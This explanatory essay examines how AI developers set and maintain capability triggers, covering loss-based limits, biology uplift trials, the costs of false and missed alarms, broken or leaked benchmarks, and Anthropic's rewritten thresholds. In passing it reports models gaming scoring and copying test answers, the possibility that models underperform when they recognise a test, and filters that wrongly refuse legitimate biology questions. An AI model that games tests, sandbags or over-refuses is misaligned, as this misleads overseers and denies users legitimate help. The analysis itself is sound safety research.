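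Larsen and colleagues reply that an overhang makes a pause harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time the pause gained. They think the proposal is good, but not as good as other ways to slow AI development. They would favour it much more if it also restricted research on better pretraining methods.

Another option is to limit the computing power that companies use to improve AI. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define which work should count. They would rather include some harmless work than leave out work that speeds up progress, since companies would have an incentive to relabel capabilities work to avoid the limit. Such a limit could cover reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so it would be better than a limit on loss for slowing progress. It would make a poor trigger,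 however, because the amount of computing power a company uses for research doesn't show how capable its latest model is.

### Loss as a signal to start testing

OpenAI's history gives some reason to expect surprises when loss falls a long way, but almost no help in predicting what they will be. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which losses, and that developers may not be testing today for the ones that appear next. The losses in his table were matched to abilities after the fact.

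The link between pretraining loss and ability may also be weaker than the table suggests. Mowshowitz doesn't doubt Pachocki's account of the mathematics results, but he asks how much of the correlation exists only because everything about AI models improves over time. The plateau shows that models with nearly the same loss can differ enormously in ability. A company can't determine from a loss of 0.76 or 0.70 whether a model could help with a biological attack.

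The choice of data narrows this gap only slightly. Loss on a company's code is probably more relevant to cyberattacks than to biology, and Pachocki admits that predicting code was a poor measure of GPT-2's and GPT-3's general abilities because of what they were trained on. A developer could also track loss on virology papers. A sharp fall would be a good reason to run biology tests early, but predicting a paper is very different from guiding a novice through the experiment.

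Loss is therefore best suited to deciding when to run the dangerous-capability tests. For example, a developer could start a full round each time loss fell by 0.02. That would mean a round about every seven weeks at METR's recent rate, or every 11 months at the earlier rate. The developer would also need a separate rule for progress after pretraining, like the fine-tuning interval in Google DeepMind's first framework.

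Flaws in the measure matter less for this use than for a binding limit. A false alarm leads only to another round of testing, and a developer can compare each model with its own predecessors without waiting for an industry-wide standard. Under a binding limit, a false alarm could halt a harmless model for months. Pachocki's version partly allows for this by basing limits on other measurements as well as perplexity. If those include tests of dangerous capabilities, developers will need tests on which their models can still score higher when they reach the limit.

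## Test scores, real danger and the cost of each kind of error

Whichever kind of trigger a developer uses, it has to decide what a high score means outside the test. Much of the disagreement about triggers is about how often a high-scoring model is actually dangerous, and how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to flag a safe one.

### Biology on screen and in the laboratory

AI models quickly caught up with biologists on written tests. LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, appeared in July 2024. Two months later, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on the LAB-Bench task of fixing errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for experts who could use the internet, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*.

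The Virology Capabilities Test covers how to fix virus experiments that have gone wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% without human help. The experts' score is better than it looks, because test-takers have to pick out every correct statement from a list. Scores from different reports may not be comparable. The newspaper says the test has 322 questions, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts 279 and uses only the 107 that don't need images. Models passed the experts well before they neared the maximum score, since even 61% leaves a lot of room for improvement.

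More realistic questions can lower scores. *LABBench2* (2026), a successor to LAB-Bench, requires written answers and often makes models find information in files. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on LAB-Bench.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could make use of AI models' knowledge. It gave 57 novices difficult biology tasks on a computer and compared work done with AI models to work done with only the internet. AI raised overall accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as "4.16 times more accurate", but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose to about three and a half times the internet-only level. On the virology test, novices with AI scored 28%, which was above the experts' average.

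AI made much less difference in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to carry out tasks that model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants worked with a harmless virus and received no technical instruction. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen 77 could also use leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Zhang and colleagues used models from the same generation, so better models probably don't explain why their novices gained more.

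Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%) and generally got further through the steps of each task. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

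The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of people to finish without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

### Why the novices failed

Some readers thought the trial confirmed that written advice can't replace hands-on skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this against the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. In one task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA and join them. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group were counted as having requested the right pieces, and 12 of them completed the task, a success rate of 21% for the hands-on part. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces, and only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method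 in their last attempt. Measured against those 29, the success rate could be as high as 41%.

Choosing the pieces requires no laboratory skill, and the AI models often gave wrong advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because those who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, it suggests that better advice alone could change the result considerably.

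Hands-on skill may also become less of an obstacle. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to join DNA successfully. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard.

People with more training might benefit more from AI than novices. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's models helped biologists with doctorates write better virology protocols much faster, although every protocol contained critical errors. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the 2025 trial with novices, scheduled a follow-up for later in 2026. The 2025 trial is good evidence that high scores on written tests did not bring a large benefit in the laboratory at the time, but weak evidence about current models.

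### AI research and hacking

Tests of AI research can overstate ability because they reward engineering and leave out judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days to write a paper, $3,000 to spend on the model and more for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as if they were conference submissions.

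The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after weak experiments, and used less than half their model budget. Their own AI reviewer rejected every draft, and they responded mainly by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results.

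Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The rejections also don't rule out a dangerous acceleration of AI research. Models could cause one without replacing researchers, as METR argued when it objected to Anthropic's staff survey. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research.

Experts overestimated novices using AI in one study and underestimated AI agents in the other. Specialists and experienced forecasters expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete the core laboratory sequence, about five times the actual share. In the research study, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors, but the agents didn't. A developer should be careful about replacing a maxed-out test with expert predictions.

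The gap between tests and reality is probably smaller for hacking, because a model works on computers in both cases. Models first completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, the test behind the proposed first-success trigger, in April 2026. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. These break-ins show that some of the skill carries over, although breaking into one organisation doesn't show that an agent could defeat strong defences elsewhere. A developer therefore shouldn't dismiss a high hacking score because biology scores have overstated real ability.

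### How likely does danger have to be?

A developer that is unsure whether its model has crossed a capability threshold can add safeguards or wait. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, C the cost of a false alarm, and L the cost of a missed one. If the developer adds safeguards, its expected loss from being wrong is (1 − p)C. If it waits, the expected loss is pL. It should therefore add safeguards when

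pL > (1 − p)C

which is the same as

p > C/(C + L)

If a missed alarm is 50 times as bad as a false one, the developer should act when the probability of danger exceeds 1/51, or about 2%.

| Cost of a missed alarm compared with a false one | Probability at which to act |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 5 times | 17% |
| 50 times | 2% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% |

Safeguards cost money even when a model really is dangerous. L is therefore the harm they would prevent minus what they cost.

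With a 2% bar, a maxed-out test can matter even if passing it is poor evidence of danger. In the earlier example of a test that 90% of harmless models also pass, a pass raised the chance of danger only from 10% to 11%, and both figures are above the bar. A fail would have lowered the chance to about 1%, so the developer could have waited. Once every new model passes, the developer can no longer get that reassurance from the test.

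The same reasoning shows how far a laboratory trial can lower the probability of danger. The 2025 trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success. If a tripling counts as dangerous and a harmless model would produce a false positive 5% of the time, finding no significant effect lowers the probability of danger from 10% to about 3%, which is still above the bar. If a doubling counts as dangerous, the probability falls only to 7%.

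These calculations use only the fact that the result was not significant. The AI group did slightly worse on the core sequence, which is somewhat more reassuring. A non-significant result alone would lower the probability of a dangerous effect from 10% to below 2% only if the trial had about an 83% chance of detecting such an effect.

### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm can block people with good reasons to use a model. Suppose a filter wrongly stops 1% of a million legitimate biology questions each month. Researchers and students then lose 10,000 answers, even if only a hundred people asked with bad intentions. METR (2026), in a post by a co-author of the laboratory trial, expects such refusals to matter more as AI becomes more useful to science.

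A false alarm can also delay a release, especially if the company has no safeguards ready. METR thinks recent filters for weapons-related questions probably took teams of engineers months to build. It recommends deploying safeguards early, because testing and customer feedback can then reduce their cost and the number of questions they wrongly refuse. A company that prepares this way loses less from later false alarms, so it can justify acting at a lower probability of danger.

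A low bar also means most alarms will be false. If a developer acts on 50 models that each have a 2% chance of being dangerous, about 49 of them will be harmless. The developer may have made the right decision every time, but its staff and customers could conclude that the alarms are worthless and ignore a real one. That risk adds to the harm from blocked questions and delays.

A developer can reduce this problem by taking cheaper measures first. If closer testing costs a hundredth as much as full safeguards, the 2% bar falls to about 0.02% for testing, provided the tests would catch a dangerous model in time. An alarm that only leads to more testing can therefore be worthwhile even if it is very often false.

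### What a missed alarm costs

The harm from a missed alarm is much harder to estimate. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. For the mid-2025 models, the uplift intervals for both the core sequence and a typical task had upper limits of about 2.6, well short of fivefold.

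Estimating that risk in dollars requires more assumptions. Suppose an outbreak would cause $1 trillion of damage and normally has a 1% chance of happening each year. A dangerous model would double that chance, and safeguards costing $100 million would prevent the increase for six months. If the model is dangerous, the safeguards would therefore remove a 0.5% chance of an outbreak, which equals $5 billion in expected damage. Subtracting the cost of the safeguards makes L $4.9 billion, or 49 times C, so the developer should apply them once the probability that the model is dangerous reaches 2%.

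If the normal chance of an outbreak is 0.1% a year instead, the safeguards prevent only $500 million of expected damage, and the threshold rises to 20%. So two people can agree completely about what a model can do and still disagree about whether it needs safeguards.

They may also disagree about whose losses to count. A company bears much of the loss from a false alarm, through lost sales and delays, but most of the damage from an attack would fall on other people. If a missed alarm does society 50 times as much harm as a false one, but the company would bear only a tenth of that harm, it would serve its own interest by waiting until the probability reaches 17%.

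The harm from waiting also depends on how the company releases the model. METR notes that a company can strengthen the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers if a later trial finds a danger. For such a model, it may be reasonable to accept more risk for a few months if misuse is unlikely. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers needed to run it), it can't take them back, so L is larger and the company should act at a lower probability.

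### How the views follow from different estimates

The case for an early trigger is strongest if false alarms do little harm. Supporters can accept many false alarms because an early alarm may require only closer testing, while a late one may leave no time to build safeguards.

Mowshowitz's presumption that a model that aces every test is dangerous makes most sense if missed alarms do great harm and companies can't be trusted to judge the remaining evidence. Supporters of expert judgement are more confident that other evidence, such as failures at ordinary work, can lower the probability of danger enough that the trigger shouldn't apply. Anthropic relied partly on such evidence when it judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below its research threshold. The case for expert judgement is also stronger if false alarms do great harm, because the trigger should then require a higher probability of danger.

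A binding limit on pretraining loss could stop many harmless models along with a dangerous one, so C is large. Its supporters must think that L is even larger or that the probability of danger is high. They can argue that a limit also covers dangers nobody has thought of, but no one can reliably estimate how likely those are.

Harder tests are worth paying for when both errors are expensive. In the outbreak example, a developer that estimates a 10% chance of danger should add safeguards, but has a 90% chance of wasting $100 million on them. A perfect test would be worth up to $90 million, the expected waste it would avoid. Real tests are worth less, but METR puts the cost of the 2025 laboratory trial at $1.9 million, so even a fairly imperfect trial could pay for itself if it finished in time to affect the decision.

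### Studies that would narrow the disagreement

Larger laboratory trials could show whether high biology scores now mean real danger. At the success rate of the internet-only group, a trial would need roughly 440 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Fewer people could be enough if the trial measured how far they got through the steps instead of counting only those who finished.

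Trials also need to happen more often. Four new frontier models came out during the 2025 trial, so METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using benchmarks to test each new model in between. If researchers ran the same benchmarks on every model used in a trial, they could learn which scores correspond to which levels of real help. At two trials a year, this would take several years, and a new kind of model might not fit the pattern.

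Some important trials will be harder to run. METR expects that recruiting teams of experts will be difficult, as will defining success when they are designing something new. Hindustan Times notes that making components of a biological weapon to measure AI's help would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers have to use harmless substitutes. The United Kingdom's new AI Biosecurity Lab could be well placed to run such trials. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the lab has £100 million of government money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic.

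For AI research, Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study with more papers and newer models. Companies could measure how much faster a project goes when agents do all the engineering, which would add evidence that outsiders lack. They could assign similar projects at random to teams with and without agents, then have reviewers judge the quality of the work without knowing which team did it.

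Companies could also measure much of the harm done by false alarms by having experts count the legitimate requests in a random sample of blocked ones, and by recording how long each safeguard delayed a release. Few outsiders can estimate this harm without such data.

No trial can directly measure how many people would attempt an attack or how much damage they would do, but evidence can still narrow the range of opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved noticeably closer together after they saw the 2025 trial's results and each other's predictions. A developer could publish its own estimates of C and L alongside its safety decision, so that others could see whether a different reasonable estimate would have changed the decision.

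## Keeping a trigger accurate over time

A trigger that is accurate when a developer sets it can be wrong a year later. Testers discover broken tasks, answers leak, and developers change the software that runs or scores the test. A company may also rewrite the capability threshold. Any of these changes can move a model across its trigger, even if the model's abilities stay the same.

### Broken tasks

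Careful screening did not keep broken tasks out of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 of those 500, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

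- In 35.5%, the tests demand details that a correct solution doesn't need. One test looks for a function by a name that the problem never mentions, so working solutions with another name fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests check for features that the description leaves out. One set of tests covers three bugs, while the description mentions only one.
- The other 5.1% have various other faults.

The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the benchmark. If no model can solve them fairly and the other 418 are sound, the effective ceiling is about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left about 3 points of headroom instead of the apparent 19.

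The audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it would mostly have missed tests that were too easy to pass. OpenAI found both faults when it audited SWE-bench Pro, the replacement it had recommended in February 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Investigator agents and a researcher judged 200 of those to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 to be broken. In July, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum post, reports a separate audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

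The best model had already scored 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, so it would be a mistake to subtract the 30% and put the ceiling at 70%. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some had tests that accepted incomplete solutions, which the engineers considered the main fault in about 69 tasks. The model must have passed at least 36 others by guessing what the tests checked for, or because it had seen the solutions. Broken tasks can therefore raise a score as well as limit it, so a trigger may fire early or late.

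Repairing a test also changes its scores. In June 2026, Epoch AI fixed errors affecting 42% of the problems in its FrontierMath benchmark, and the hardest tier went from 50 problems to 43. Suppose 20 of a test's 100 tasks are impossible and a model solves 60 of the others. Once the testers remove the impossible tasks, the same model scores 75%. A trigger of 70% on the old test must rise to 87.5% on the new one, or it will fire for a model that has not improved.

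### Leaked answers

Contamination means that a test's questions or answers were in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified was particularly exposed to this because its problems come from public software projects, which many companies train models on.

To look for contamination, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, with a judge checking what they revealed. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. In one case, Gemini needed only the problem's ID number. These results show that the models had been trained on some of the material, but not how much this raised their scores.

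GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which is a better indication of the size of the effect. One required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months.

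Contamination can cause a false alarm, and it can also give a developer an excuse to dismiss a real one. Nobody can easily tell how much of a score increase on a leaked test comes from memorization. Keeping the test private reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's own evaluations leaked into its training data, after a mechanism meant to exclude such material failed repeatedly.

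A model can also find the answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. Testers can fix this by removing the histories, which is easier than making a trained model forget an answer.

### Harnesses, scoring rules and estimators

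On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. A trigger set at 80% would have fired only with the second harness.

A standard harness, like a fixed token budget, makes results comparable, but attackers don't have to use it. A developer therefore needs one fixed harness to track the trend and another that it keeps improving to find out what the model can do.

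Scoring rules can matter just as much. In June 2026, METR put GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. If horizons double every four months, the gap between the lowest and highest figures is about a year and a half of progress. METR did not consider the figures robust, and its tasks could then reliably measure horizons only up to 16 hours, far below the two higher figures.

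A run in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring doesn't show whether the model could have done the task properly, so counting the run as a failure may understate the model's ability and counting it as a success may overstate it. The best solution is to fix the flaw and run the task again. If there is no time for that, a developer that wants to rule out a capability should count the run as a success.

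The statistical method is a smaller source of error, but it can still reverse a decision. METR's March 2026 correction cut recent time horizons by up to 20%, equivalent to a little over a month of progress at the same rate. A 20% cut would have moved a model measured at 45 hours down to 36, below a 40-hour trigger.

Whether the trigger should move too depends on why the developer chose 40 hours. If the developer thinks a working week of unsupervised hacking would be dangerous, the trigger should stay at 40 hours, and the model is further from it than it seemed. But if the developer chose 40 hours because an earlier model with that measured horizon had done something alarming, it has to recalculate the earlier model's horizon and move the trigger to match.

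### Models that recognise tests

These corrections don't help if a model performs worse because it recognises a test. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report argues that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the evidence, the models do poorly at reasoning without writing their thoughts down, hiding what they are doing, and misbehaving only on selected occasions.

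This evidence also comes from tests, so a model that was good at hiding its abilities might hide that skill too. Anthropic acknowledges that it could be wrong about its models' covert abilities, and that many of its other conclusions would then fail. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's claim is probably true for now, but he gives more weight than Anthropic does to the possibility that models behave differently when they suspect a test.

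He also thinks a model that deliberately underperformed would probably be caught over time, whereas one that was simply less motivated on some kinds of work would be harder to catch.

A safety margin can't cover an error of unknown size, but a developer can at least check whether test results match the model's performance in real use. If a model regularly completes work for customers that it fails in similar tests, the tests underestimate the model, and the developer should not use them to rule out any capability. This check is weaker for weapons research because the developer has few legitimate examples to compare.

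### Anthropic's rewritten thresholds

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July. Anthropic (2026) lists the changes and its reasons on a public page. Two of the thresholds now read very differently:

| Threshold | Earlier wording | Wording in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research | In 2025, two levels: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically accelerating progress. In February 2026, the policy spoke of compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or doubling the rate of AI progress |
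| Novel chemical or biological weapons | A model can "significantly help" threat actors | A model can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier |

Anthropic changed its research threshold in April to clarify that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. Some readers had thought that doubling researchers' productivity would be enough. Anthropic gives the example of a company that normally gains ninefold a year from more computing power and better methods. Doubling its rate of progress would mean gaining 81-fold in a year, which may take much more than doubling its researchers' output.

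In the survey on Claude Opus 4.6, the median estimate was that the model had already doubled people's productivity. Under the looser reading, this would have been evidence that the model reached the threshold in February, although METR doubts that staff can estimate such effects well.

The baseline also changed. Progress now has to be twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. For example, METR's time horizons doubled about every seven months over the long run, and twice that pace is a doubling every three and a half months. But if the fastest pace without much help from AI was a doubling every four months, the threshold would require a doubling every two.

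Supporters can call the changes corrections because the new research threshold covers the case METR raised, in which AI greatly accelerates research without replacing any researcher.

The new weapons threshold is also more precise. The old wording, "significantly help", could include a model that only saves experts time. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, says Claude Mythos Preview already saved experts substantial time. The new version requires that a well-funded team could use the model for work that would otherwise need one of a few hundred leading specialists. The harm must also be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Outside experts could test a model against this description more easily than against the old one.

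The case for calling the changes a retreat is stronger for weapons than for research. The Next Web reports that, according to the August Risk Report, Anthropic's models may provide significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. That description of uplift sounds very close to the old wording. Mowshowitz objects that the new version considers only models that replace scarce expertise and ignores other ways models could help. He expects companies to adjust a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would accept a looser rule given good evidence, but wants a much higher standard for changing a rule when a decision is pending.

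The February rewrite changed more than these two thresholds. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the rewrite dropped radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber operations and the effective-compute checkpoints. It also replaced fixed safety levels with a requirement for a strong argument that the risk is low, and Anthropic itself decides whether the argument is strong enough. Anthropic replies that it can't yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model has crossed a threshold. It adds that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

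Whatever its motive, Anthropic raised the weapons threshold, and a model that could have triggered the old rule no longer triggers the new one. This has a limited immediate effect on safeguards, because the lower of the two weapons thresholds already requires ASL-3 protections. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic commits to at least that level for both. Crossing the higher threshold would extend the protections to more uses. Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry protect models above that threshold against much better-resourced attackers, but it does not promise to do so alone.

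### A maintenance procedure

A developer could check a benchmark trigger regularly, as reactor technicians check a trip setpoint. Companies and testers already take some of the necessary steps, but others are still proposals.

| Step | Status | Example or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the test version, harness and budget | Partly practised | ARC Prize has a standard harness. Ulurmak and Kurban propose locked versions and preset numbers of attempts |
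| Rerun reference models | Practised by some testers | METR re-estimated 14 older models in January 2026 |
| State the trigger on a confidence bound | Proposed | Anterola and colleagues' rule for simulated cyberattacks |
| Set a minimum headroom | Proposed | Retire the test once the best score comes too close to the effective ceiling |
| Set an expiry date | Proposed | Anthropic's 2025 policy set dates for retesting models, but not for retiring tests |
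| Name the replacement in advance | Partly practised | Google DeepMind had 13 harder cyber challenges ready |
| Log every change | Practised for policies | Anthropic publishes old versions and its reasons for changing them |
| Have outsiders audit the process | Partly practised | METR reviews some of Anthropic's reports |

To keep a trigger accurate, a developer can record everything that affects the score, including how it counts cheating, and keep a few older models with known results. After any change to the test, it runs those models again. If their scores move, it converts the trigger to the new scale before testing a new model. The Center for AI Safety did a simple version of this check in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. It first reproduced OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.4, and it documented its hardware because that can affect scores. One model checks only one point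 on the scale, so a developer would do better with a weak, a middling and a strong one.

To rule a capability out, the developer should compare the trigger with the top of the confidence interval for the model's score. In the earlier worked example, the allowances for growth and elicitation alone put the trigger at 74%. The top of the 95% interval passes 74% once a model solves 25 of 40 tasks (62.5%) or 136 of 200 (68%), so a larger test produces fewer false alarms. Few benchmark researchers report these intervals. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

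Evaluators need to know the effective ceiling to apply a minimum headroom, so they have to audit the tasks first. At least six months before OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, the best score was 74.9%, less than 9 points below the ceiling implied by a later audit. A 10-point minimum would have meant retiring the test then, but nobody had done the audit yet, and the headroom appeared to be 25 points.

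The expiry date protects against a ceiling nobody has noticed. If ability grows by 0.25 units a month on the logistic scale, a model that scores 50% today will reach 90% in about nine months. The developer could set the test to expire then, unless a new audit showed that it still had enough headroom. SWE-bench Pro would have needed a shorter period, since its best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

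Naming a replacement test in advance is useful only if someone has checked that test. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February and withdrew the recommendation in July, so a developer that had moved its trigger there would have had to move it again within five months. The replacement should go through the same audit as the old test, while models still score in the middle of the range on both.

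A log should show how each change affects the safety margin. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation methods. It then extended the testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work. That aim was reasonable, but at a growth rate of 0.25 units a month, the longer interval adds 0.75 units of growth that the margin must cover. The log does not record a corresponding change to any trigger.

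Anthropic could also make it easier to tell corrections from retreats by judging each new model against both the old and the new wording for a time. If the two results differed, readers would see what the change had done. A stricter rule would apply a looser threshold only to models whose training began after the company announced it, so that no company could loosen a threshold to release a model it had already built.

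Outside auditors can check the tasks, the transcripts and the reasons for each change. They also need to revisit their findings when the evidence changes. METR has promised to revise its review of Anthropic's research evidence again if the company's corrections materially affect its opinion. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust now has the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports.

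Auditors should also check that the safeguards a trigger requires are running. Anthropic introduced filters for biological weapons with its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, but The Next Web reports that they did not cover its human-feedback platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 contractors had around 133 million exchanges with the models in that time. A later review found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic changed its February 2026 estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low".
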